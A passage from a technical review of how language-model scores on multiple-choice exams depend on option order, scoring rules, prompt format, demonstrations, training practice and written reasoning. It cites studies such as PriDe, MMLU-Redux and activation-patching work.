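|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9,000, £10,800, £12,000, £20,000 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
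| £10,800, £12,000, £20,000, £9,000 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| £12,000, £20,000, £9,000, £10,800 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| £20,000, £9,000, £10,800, £12,000 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Estimated prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model chooses £12,000, the right answer, in only two of the four orders. The estimated prior is the geometric mean of the probabilities in each column, with the four means rescaled to add up to one. Every column contains each option once, so the beliefs contribute equally to all four means and cancel out when the means are rescaled.

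Dividing the first row by the prior gives about 0.47, 1.18, 2.12 and 0.94, so the choice changes from B to C.

Running every question in four orders would quadruple the number of runs. PriDe does this for only a small share of the questions, uses them to estimate the model's prior preference for each letter, and applies that estimate to the rest. With a 5% share, this takes about 15% more runs than an ordinary test. PriDe resembles Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, but it estimates the bias from real exam questions instead of from "N/A". It relies on the letter preference being similar across questions.

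Demonstrations can change a model's prior over answer letters. LLaMA-30B avoided C without demonstrations and favoured it with five. If many of an exam's right answers are at C, a change like this raises the five-shot score even if the model is no better at choosing the right content. Removing this part of the five-shot gain requires estimating the prior separately for each prompt.

### Newer models on certification exams

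Reordering the options still changes some answers from much stronger models. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models sample exams for software testers. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that passed all 30 exams, they collected about 87 questions that each model had answered correctly, then altered them in six ways. Reordering the options led to four errors from GPT-5 and five from Gemini, while replacing words with synonyms led to three from GPT-5 and eight from Gemini.

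These counts probably overstate the effect of the changes. A model can only lose points on questions it had already answered correctly. GPT-5 can also give different answers to an identical prompt, and Ul Haq and Cabot do not report rerunning the unchanged questions as a control, so some of the errors may come from this variation. The figure of about 5% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the errors caused by reordering than to an estimate of the change in exam score.

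Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They gave three recent models 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software teams, and ran every combination of model and prompt five times. The highest and lowest scores for each combination differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A one-point difference between two formats, each tested once, might therefore come from chance variation in the model's replies.

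### Reading order and repeated prompts

The order of the text matters partly because most current language models are decoder-only, which means the computation at each token can use that token and earlier ones but not later ones. The model processes the words of the Alder question before it reaches the four amounts. It processes option A without B, C or D, and option D with access to all the others. It can use the whole prompt only when it reaches "Answer:" at the end.

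*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes including the prompt twice as a simple remedy. In the second copy, the model can process the question after seeing the options, and option A after seeing option D. A model that writes out its reasoning can get a similar benefit by restating the question, but an answer-only test doesn't allow that.

Demonstrations come before the test question, so they can affect how the model processes it, but the model can't reprocess them in light of it. They also don't let the model process the question after seeing its options. Repeating the prompt is therefore a useful comparison for a five-shot test, because it adds text without adding solved questions.

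### One model read by several rules

In 2023, Hugging Face investigated why reported MMLU scores for the open model LLaMA-65B differed, and compared three test programs. The original MMLU program used letter-probability scoring and gave 63.6%. Stanford's program, which required the right letter to be the most probable of all tokens, gave 63.7%. The third program compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and its option's text, and gave 48.8%. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the entire 15-point gap.

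The letter to which an instruction-tuned model gives the highest probability can also differ from the answer it goes on to write, as *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) documents. For example, a model may give B the highest probability among the four letters, but begin its reply with "The" and finally choose C. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the options or selecting the answer by another method can change the order of models on a leaderboard.

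Molfese and colleagues compared scoring rules on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. One zero-shot prompt left the form of the reply open, and another asked for a fixed form such as "Answer: C". The five-shot prompt presented the demonstrations as earlier turns in a conversation. They scored the models by letter probabilities, by matching text patterns, and with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers from replies. The table gives average accuracy in percent and two gains calculated by subtraction.

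| Scoring rule | Zero-shot, open form | Zero-shot, fixed form | Five-shot | Gain over open form | Gain over fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 58.3 | 57.8 | 60.5 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Text patterns | 57.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 | +2.5 | +2.6 |
| xFinder | 59.7 | 58.0 | 60.7 | +1.0 | +2.7 |

When the zero-shot prompt specifies the form of the answer, the five-shot gain is almost the same under all three scoring rules. When it doesn't, the gain ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 points depending on the rule. On the science and mathematics subjects, five-shot accuracy is 1.4 points higher than open zero-shot accuracy when scored by letter probabilities, but 0.7 points lower when scored with xFinder.

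The open prompt allows up to 512 tokens, so a model can reason before it chooses, and xFinder can score the answer it reaches. The open zero-shot test is therefore not an answer-only test. The fixed-form prompt is a better baseline for the five-shot score because it specifies the reply format without including solved questions.

### Errors in extracting the answer

Molfese and colleagues asked four people to identify the chosen answer in 1,000 replies to find out which rule best reflects the model's reply. The next table shows how closely each rule agreed with the people, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

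| Scoring rule | Zero-shot, open form | Zero-shot, fixed form | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, larger version | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 |

Letter probabilities match the written answer least well, especially when the reply can take any form. They agree more closely with human judgement when the prompt includes the fixed-form instruction than when it includes five demonstrations. Text patterns fail mostly because they find no match. They missed 5.5% of replies to the open prompt, compared with 0.6% for the fixed-form prompt and 0.8% for the five-shot prompt.

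xFinder, a trained extractor, makes different errors. One reply argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "B. Africa", although Europe was option A. The human readers treated such contradictions as invalid, but xFinder accepted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted their final answer, and the larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of them as invalid.

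An extractor can also answer the question itself. When Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that chose no option, the larger version assigned a letter to as many as 58.9% of them on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those letters were right, far above chance. The model's score then partly reflects the extractor's knowledge. This can happen more often when many replies are unclear, which can raise the zero-shot score more than the five-shot score and make the gain from examples look smaller.

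### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring rule. They wrote 12 templates for multiple-choice questions and tested seven instruction-tuned models with no demonstrations. Four templates numbered the options instead of lettering them, and five asked for a set phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]". For the four open models, they compared scoring by letter probability with scoring by a judge, a second language model that decides whether the written reply matches the right answer.

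On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under letter-probability scoring, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a judge graded the model's written answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest letter-probability score was at chance level even though the model usually wrote the right answer, probably because a letter was not the natural next token under some templates. If a template asks the model to begin with "I have chosen option", its first token should be "I", and the ranking of A, B, C and D at that point may mean very little.

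With the judge, the order of the four open models was also more consistent across templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates give the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions per test.

| Test | Correlation, letter probabilities | Correlation, judge | Questions marked alike under all 12 templates |
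|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

These results are good evidence that letter-probability scoring can create a large apparent sensitivity to format. The standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B also fell, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the effect isn't limited to one generation of models. The results are weaker evidence that the models' answers hardly depend on the format, because a stable average accuracy can hide changes on individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three tests, Gemma-2's result changed between templates on almost half of the sampled questions.

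The judged replies may also contain reasoning, because most of the templates don't forbid it and the judge ignores any explanation. Hua and colleagues therefore compared a choice made at the first token with one that might follow reasoning. That reasoning could explain why the answer to an accounting question is stable. A closer test of answer-only scoring would use templates that all require a single option label, and would accept that label in any recognisable form.

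The choice of tests and models also limits the result. None of the three multiple-choice tests is a professional exam, although GPQA Diamond contains expert-level questions. The open models in the direct comparison had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Correlations over four models are coarse, since swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

The missing-letter explanation doesn't fully account for the results of Sclar and colleagues either. They also ranked the permitted answers by probability, but each of their prompts included at least one demonstration in the same format as the test question, so the prompt showed what should come next. Large spreads remained. The spreads were even larger when they required the generated text to begin with the right answer, which supports the point that strict scoring rules exaggerate sensitivity. The scoring rule therefore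 seems to explain much of the variation but not all of it.

### What a clear instruction changes

A vague prompt can affect which answer a model chooses as well as how readable its reply is. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their four multiple-choice sets included MMLU.

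On the multiple-choice sets, the spread across prompts averaged 20–30% for minimal prompts and 2–3% for prompts with instructions, but average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions. The instructions therefore helped mainly by preventing very poor scores under particular wordings. MMLU's usual prompt is closer to the minimal kind, since its opening line describes the questions but contains no instruction.

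With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B often assigned the permitted answers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. Across prompts, the probability of the permitted answers was positively correlated with accuracy (0.76). This supports Guo and colleagues' proposal to check the option mass.

On a news classification task, however, the instructions gave every model lower accuracy than the minimal prompts did, and some base models also did worse with them on other classification tasks. On the Scrum questions, Vilar and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than whether the prompt was plain, asked for reasoning or asked the model to rely on the official guide. Their three models are all newer and stronger than the ones Pecher and colleagues used, and the questions were close to a real certification exam.

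These formats are all multiple-choice, and models are more sensitive to changes in the type of question. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) supplemented multiple-choice exam questions with versions rewritten as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before further training, GLM4-9B solved only 12% of the items in every one of the four forms.

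### Whether demonstrations reduce format sensitivity

Demonstrations usually reduce format sensitivity, but not for every model, and a clear instruction can provide much of the same benefit. Google reported in 2021 that the accuracy of FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, varied less across templates when the prompt contained demonstrations. Pecher and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most consistent of the remedies they tried. Demonstrations raised accuracy and reduced variation most when the model was also instruction-tuned.

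Pecher and colleagues used two demonstrations for each possible answer. For a four-option exam that makes eight, which balances the answer letters better than the usual five can. When the prompt already had a clear instruction, adding demonstrations did not significantly change the probabilities of the permitted answers. Instructions and demonstrations both seem to indicate what kind of reply to give.

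Lim and Lim found a weaker effect when they changed only the option labels. Their prompts told the model which labels to use. Under their exact-match rule, average accuracy on MMLU without demonstrations was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Removing that instruction significantly lowered the scores for numbers and Roman numerals and widened the range across label styles by 9 points on average.

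On MMLU-Pro, three demonstrations narrowed the range for 12 of the 20 models and widened it for eight. The average range fell by 4.3 points, but by only about one point when two 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models are excluded. Those two models answered only about 600 questions each, so their results are less certain.

The effect of demonstrations on accuracy also varied with the labels. Three demonstrations changed average accuracy by +3.1 points with letters, −0.2 with numbers and +3.3 with Roman numerals, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With numbers, 98.8% of replies were already readable without demonstrations, so readability could barely improve. With Roman numerals, the readable share rose from 44% to 56%, but this wasn't statistically significant either.

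Many of the unreadable replies were numbers. When Lim and Lim also counted numbers as acceptable, the number of models with more than 80% acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13 without demonstrations and from 6 to 15 with three demonstrations. A program that read "2" as the second option would have marked some of these replies correct. The exact-match rule therefore causes part of the apparent sensitivity to labels, as Hua and colleagues would predict.

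A five-shot prompt can make a model reply with a single letter every time, but its choices can still depend on which letter the right answer has. Zheng and colleagues found that demonstrations could reduce this selection bias but also change its direction, with no clear pattern within a model family.

### Testing over many formats

If a score depends on the format, an examiner can test several formats and report the average and the spread. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) called for this in *State of What Art?*, after a large study found significant differences in accuracy across rewordings of the same prompt. Suppose a model takes the same law exam in five formats, each with no demonstrations and with five:

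| Format | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| 2 | 66 | 65 | −1 |
| 3 | 61 | 66 | +5 |
| 4 | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| 5 | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| Average | 61 | 65 | +4 |

Zero-shot scores vary by 11 points across the formats and five-shot scores by 6, both more than the average gain of 4 points from demonstrations. Comparing zero-shot results in format 2 with five-shot results in format 4 would suggest that demonstrations lower the score by 4 points. Comparing zero-shot results in format 4 with five-shot results in format 5 would suggest that they raise it by 13. The zero-shot and five-shot prompts therefore need to have the same format apart from the demonstrations.

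Pairing the scores by format, like pairing by question, makes the estimate of the average gain more precise. The five gains have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.2/√5, or 1.4 points. Treating the zero-shot and five-shot scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.3 points. The average gain is 2.8 paired standard errors from zero, which is about the threshold for statistical significance with only five formats. The result is therefore borderline even before allowing for uncertainty from the choice of exam questions.

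In this example, demonstrations help most in formats where zero-shot prompting works badly. They add 7 points in format 4, which has the lowest zero-shot score, and lower the score by 1 point in format 2, which has the highest. An examiner who tunes the format separately for each kind of prompt would report 66% zero-shot and 68% few-shot, a gain of only 2 points. That figure is useful to someone who can search for a good format, but the average gain of 4 points is more useful to someone who will pick a format without testing it.

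Testing every format on every question is expensive, but there are cheaper methods. PromptEval, by Polo and colleagues (2024), estimates the distribution of accuracy across many prompts from a limited number of runs. FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues, uses half of its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of questions, then tests the formats that look most extreme on more questions. For GPT-3.5, searching 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

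The average score and the spread of scores depend on which formats the examiner includes. Including Hua and colleagues' set-phrase templates would greatly widen the spread under letter-probability scoring, even though no sensible examiner would use them with that rule. A useful set contains formats that people might choose and that suit the scoring rule.

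## Evidence from model internals and from training

On CFinBench, three demonstrations raised the score of the base Llama3-8B by 11.4 points but lowered the tuned version's score by 0.3 points. Both versions answered the same questions, so the difference must come from their training. Researchers have looked for the cause by examining models' internal computation and by changing how models are trained.

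### Linking an option to its letter

To answer a lettered question, a model has to choose an option and then produce the letter printed beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second ability symbol binding. It corresponds to m in the formula A = v[km + (1 − km)g]. The pairing of C with £12,000 exists only in the Alder prompt, so the model can't have stored it in its weights and has to work it out from the prompt.

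Their measure is the proportion of plurality agreement. The examiner puts the options in every possible order, notes which option the model picks each time, and takes the share of orders that produce the most frequent pick, whether or not that pick is correct. Four options have 24 possible orders. If a model picked £12,000 in 15 of them, £10,800 in six and £20,000 in three, its agreement on the Alder question would be 15/24, or 62.5%. A model that always answered A would score 25%, because each option is labelled A in six of the orders.

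Robinson and colleagues tried this on 100 school science questions. Self-agreement was close to 25% for GPT-2 and a small instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. It was higher for the full-sized GPT-3, and about twice GPT-3's level for two models that OpenAI had trained further from it, one on code and one on instructions. Demonstrations raised self-agreement in every model, most noticeably in GPT-3.

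But GPT-3 still scored lower than its successors when given five demonstrations. The table gives five-shot accuracy on all 500 science questions, scored by letter and by the probability of each option's text. The text scores use the best of three ways of adjusting for length and wording.

| Model | By letter | By option text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3 trained further on instructions | 77.4 | 58.4 |
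| GPT-3 trained further on code | 83.0 | 65.6 |

GPT-3 trails the instruction-tuned model by 36 points when scored by letter but by only one point when scored by option text. Much of the apparent difference in science knowledge is therefore a difference in handling answer letters, and GPT-3's five-shot score on MMLU may understate its knowledge for the same reason.

A model can bind letters to options correctly and still show low agreement. If it finds two options almost equally likely, a slight preference for one letter can change its pick. Questions that need no knowledge test binding more cleanly.

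### Tracing the answer through the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Activation patching shows which layers and heads affect the answer. For the Alder question, it would go like this:

1. Run the model with £12,000 at C, where it answers C.
2. Move £12,000 to A and run the model again. It answers A. Save its internal state at the last token after every layer.
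3. Repeat the first run, but replace the state after one layer with the saved state from the second run.
4. Check whether the answer changes from C to A, then try the next layer.

If the swap has no effect through layer 23 but changes the answer at layer 24, the information that determines the answer letter reached the last token at around layer 24.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied this method to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They used zero-shot prompts from six MMLU subjects in which it did well. Of its roughly 5,200 attention heads and other layer components, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. The process seems to run as follows:

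1. Early and middle layers mark each letter with its place in the list (first item, second item and so on).
2. In layer 24, a "content gatherer" head carries information from the text of the right option to the last token.
3. In later layers, "correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching place in the list, and raise the probability of the letter there.

Lieberum and colleagues present the full chain as a hypothesis and tested its last step most thoroughly. That step depends partly on the familiar labels A, B, C and D. When they replaced these with random capital letters, their simplified description of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly at the task itself.

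Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not select the correct letter. With five demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% on MMLU when scored by letter and 32% when scored by option text, while the largest version got 68% and 65%. Lieberum and colleagues then wrote questions that required only copying, such as which of four options matches a given fragment of a word. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so their replies had the right form but did not favour the correct letter, and making those replies more readable would not have helped.

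Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) examined smaller and newer models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, mostly with three demonstrations in the prompt. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, the swap changed the answer at layer 24, where a single attention head was responsible. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, then raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the options had labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

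The same paper also compares Olmo's computation with three demonstrations and with none. Accuracy was similar, but the chosen letter ended up with nearly all of the probability when Olmo had demonstrations, and did not get far ahead of other tokens when it had none. In this comparison, demonstrations raised the total probability on the option letters but hardly affected which letter Olmo chose.

This is the most direct internal evidence about what demonstrations do, but it covers only questions that the model answered correctly. A five-shot gain consists of questions that the model gets wrong with no demonstrations and right with five, and neither study traced such a question through the layers. The Chinchilla results don't show what happens on these questions either, because the tracing used no demonstrations and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the important layers vary with the number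 of demonstrations. A later study, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), also treats deciding on an option and binding it to a letter as two stages.

### When a model acquires the skill

Wiegreffe and colleagues used a copying test to find when Olmo 7B learned to answer lettered questions. A typical item is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four colours to choose from. All of their finished models could write the right colour every time, so errors on the lettered version came from the format. Across checkpoints of the base model, accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000. The prompts included three demonstrations, which evidently helped little before the model had acquired the skill.

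*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar order when it tested the same facts through several kinds of question. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. Of the facts that the paper could evaluate, only 72.3% were available in multiple-choice form by the expected step. The model must therefore choose some wrong letters because it fails to retrieve the fact in this form, and better binding would not fix those errors.

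Developers can also train models directly to bind letters to options. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) describes a method that adds a penalty when the model gives the right letter a low probability and uses wrong pairings of letters and options as negative examples. The aim is to raise m without teaching the model any law or accounting.

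### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much of the progress on MMLU came from practice with such questions. They tested 56 base models with the usual five-shot prompt and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which models stay at chance, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power, which came to 7.3 points.

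They then trained every model on the same 100,000 or so questions from other multiple-choice tests, and θ fell to 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, often rising from chance by more than ten points. As a check, they trained only older models on these questions, and the trained models scored 8.6 points higher than the same models without the training. That gap also closed after they trained both groups further.

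The newer models had probably already been trained on exam-style questions. Technical reports from late 2023 onwards describe mixing instructions into the main training data, or rewriting some of that data as questions and answers, so even models that developers call "base" may have been trained on a great many such questions.

Removing the letters had much the same effect as equal practice. The table gives the estimated gap between newer and older models, in points.

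| Test | Scored by option text | Lettered options | Lettered, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not because they know more for a given amount of computing power. The researchers got similar results with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

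Every MMLU prompt in this experiment already contained five solved questions, yet the older models were still seven points behind. Five examples are evidently a poor substitute for thousands seen in training, so a small five-shot gain doesn't show that a model was familiar with the format. The model may have been so unfamiliar with lettered questions that five examples could not help, as with the smaller Chinchilla models.

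### Practice and leaked questions

Practising a test's format can help a model on any test of that type, just as working through old tax law papers teaches a student how the questions are set. If the training data include the test questions themselves, which researchers call contamination, the model gains an advantage only on those questions.

The results on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag suggest that the newer models' advantage comes from practice rather than memorised answers. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should also have done better when scored by option text, and they did not. The older models also caught up after training on other tests, which could not have given them the answer key. This counts against the possibility that newer models had memorised only the letters from the key, which scoring by option text would not detect. These results make contamination an unlikely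 explanation for the seven-point gap as a whole, but they do not rule it out in a particular model.

Practice and memorised answers also affect the five-shot gain differently. Practice raises the zero-shot score, which leaves less for demonstrations to add. Memorised answers might do the same, but the gain should then return on newly written questions. A model with enough practice should show a small gain on those questions too.

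### Does tuning without demonstrations weaken few-shot performance?

Some models scored lower on C-Eval with five demonstrations than with none. The C-Eval paper suggests that this may be because their instruction tuning included few or no demonstrations. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's FLAN, offers a reason why instruction tuning would at least shrink the gain from demonstrations. A prompt without demonstrations may look unlike anything in a base model's training text, and instruction tuning makes such prompts familiar. That would raise the zero-shot score without changing the few-shot score, whereas under the C-Eval hypothesis the few-shot score falls.

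Comparing a base model with its tuned version can separate the two. The first four rows use the three-shot CFinBench scores already given. The other rows use five-shot MMLU scores from *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Effect of tuning on zero-shot score | Effect of tuning on few-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +15.4 | +3.7 |
| Baichuan2-13B | +9.2 | +3.1 |
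| Qwen1.5-32B | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| Yi1.5-34B | +1.7 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.5 | +13.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | −0.6 |

The hypothesis fails as a general account of instruction tuning, since tuning lowered the few-shot score in only two of the eight pairs. In the first three rows, the gain from demonstrations shrank because the zero-shot score rose more than the few-shot score did. The hypothesis does fit Yi1.5-34B, and it fits Chinese-Alpaca-13B on C-Eval itself, where the tuned model scored 6.6 points below its base version with five demonstrations.

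It may still be right about tuning that leaves demonstrations out, since developers rarely say what their data contain. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that its tuning data, which mix several kinds of prompt, produced better results on MMLU than earlier collections, but it also had more tasks and templates, so the improvement can't be credited to the mixture of prompts alone. *MindLLM* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that a broad range of instructions did little for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whereas data tailored to Chinese school subjects raised its accuracy on those subjects by more than 15%. Such data can teach facts as well as format. A proper test would tune two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with demonstrations and one without, and compare their few-shot scores.

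More recent evidence suggests the opposite, that instruction tuning can make a model rely more on demonstrations. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that without demonstrations, the tuned version of Llama3-70B solved 33 percentage points fewer school mathematics problems than the base version. With eight demonstrations, the difference was only four points. This is weak evidence about answer-only exams, because the models wrote out their reasoning and a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base models also generated text with a different method, which forces the attempts to start differently. Two of the base models have almost identical results on a medical test, which suggests a copying error.

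### Gains by letter and by option text

Lee and colleagues scored each MMLU question both by letter and by option text. They drew the demonstrations at random five times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy with zero and five demonstrations.

| Model | By letter | By option text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 42.25 → 33.37 (−8.88) | 34.10 → 36.94 (+2.84) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 45.79 → 47.28 (+1.49) | 35.07 → 36.76 (+1.69) |
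| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 56.97 → 57.65 (+0.68) | 38.09 → 42.24 (+4.15) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 58.62 → 61.64 (+3.02) | 38.42 → 40.92 (+2.50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 64.68 → 66.80 (+2.12) | 41.35 → 46.85 (+5.50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 65.41 → 68.95 (+3.54) | 41.88 → 48.46 (+6.58) |
| Mistral-7B, base | 60.02 → 63.19 (+3.17) | 40.76 → 46.01 (+5.25) |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 60.28 → 62.57 (+2.29) | 44.05 → 48.68 (+4.63) |

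Neither scoring method can produce an unreadable reply, so none of these gains comes from v. Demonstrations lowered the smallest base model's letter score by almost nine points but raised its text score by nearly three. Since the text score rose, the model's knowledge of the subject can't have collapsed, and the letter score probably fell because the model got worse at choosing the letter. Most of the drop came with the first demonstration, as it would if the model were copying that demonstration's answer.

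In these figures, averaged over five draws and the whole test set, one demonstration raised the tuned Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by two points. Han and colleagues had earlier found that one demonstration lowered it by 5.6 points, but that loss probably reflects their particular demonstration or prompt.

Lee and colleagues apparently did not match demonstrations to the subject of the test question. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a law question would usually have followed demonstrations from other fields. Relevant facts in the demonstrations are therefore unlikely to explain the gains of two or three points by letter.

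### How much of the gain is unfamiliarity

Demonstrations sometimes raise scores almost entirely by showing the model an unfamiliar answer format. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, when scored by letter, got 25.2% (chance) with no demonstrations and 56.1% with five. When scored by option text, it got 78.5% with none and 78.7% with five. The model could already pick out most of the right endings, and the demonstrations added 31 points by showing it how to answer with letters.

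On professional exams, the best evidence that unfamiliarity with the task accounts for a large share of the gain from demonstrations comes from Llama3-8B on CFinBench. Its tuned version scored higher without demonstrations than the base version did with three, so the demonstrations seem to have helped the base model mostly by making the task familiar. The same explanation probably applies to other large gains by base models of that period.

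Most of the models in the MMLU comparison gained about two to three and a half points when answering by letter, and unfamiliarity with the answer format could account for all or only part of these smaller gains. Gains when answering by option text do not establish that something other than letters is involved, because that format has its own conventions and demonstrations show what a typical answer looks like.

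An experiment could settle how much of the five-shot gain comes from unfamiliarity by measuring a model's gain over zero-shot before and after the kind of practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provided. They tested MMLU only with demonstrations in the prompt, so their results lack the zero-shot MMLU scores needed for this comparison. If practice cut the gain from six points to one without lowering the five-shot score, unfamiliarity would account for about five of the six points. The remaining point would need another explanation, such as a better choice among the options.

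## Comparison with chain-of-thought and reasoning models

A model that writes a chain of thought before its answer can work through the steps that answer-only demonstrations leave out. On exams that involve calculation, this can change the score much more than adding five demonstrations to the prompt does.

### Why written steps can change an answer

A language model passes every token through the same stack of layers. If it has to give a letter immediately, the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. If it writes other tokens first, each one is fed back in as input, so the next pass can build on the last. A model with 32 layers that writes 50 tokens before its answer can run a calculation through as many as 51 × 32, or 1,632, layers. The text also stores intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to keep them all in its internal state.

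Extra tokens can sometimes help even if they are meaningless. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) in which models did better after producing such tokens, apparently because of the additional computation.

Neither benefit matters much for a question such as which vitamin prevents scurvy. The model has either learned that it is vitamin C or it hasn't, and writing three sentences first is unlikely to change that. An invented dosage question needs more work:

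```
A child weighs 18 kg and needs 40 mg of a drug per kg per day,
in three equal doses. The syrup contains 125 mg in 5 ml.
How much syrup is one dose?
A. 1.9 ml
B. 9.6 ml
C. 28.8 ml
D. 48 ml
Answer:
```

The working has four steps:

1. The daily amount is 18 × 40 = 720 mg.
2. One dose is 720 / 3 = 240 mg.
3. The syrup contains 125 / 5 = 25 mg per ml.
4. The volume is 240 / 25 = 9.6 ml, so the answer is B.

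A model that skips the division by three gets 28.8 ml, which is option C, and the other wrong options also match likely mistakes. A large model may well have enough layers for these steps, but it has to get all of them right without writing anything down. Suppose it gets each step right 85% of the time without writing and 98% of the time with it. It then gets all four right 52% of the time without writing and 92% with it. In the formula A = v[km + (1 − km)g], written reasoning in this example raises k, the share of questions whose right option the model can identify.

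Reasoning can also lower a score. A long reply may reach its length limit before it gives an answer letter, which lowers v, the share of readable replies. A mistake in the reasoning can lead the model away from a correct option it would have chosen without reasoning. Reasoning has little benefit on recall questions to offset these losses.

### Five-shot reasoning on C-Eval

Huang and colleagues also ran C-Eval with five demonstrations that included explanations. They had GPT-4 draft each explanation from the right answer, then revised it. They used fewer than five demonstrations when the longer prompt didn't fit in a model's input. The table compares the results with five-shot answer-only accuracy, for the whole exam and for a hard subset of eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

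| Model | All subjects: answer-only → reasoning | Hard subset: answer-only → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 → 68.3 (−0.4) | 54.9 → 56.8 (+1.9) |
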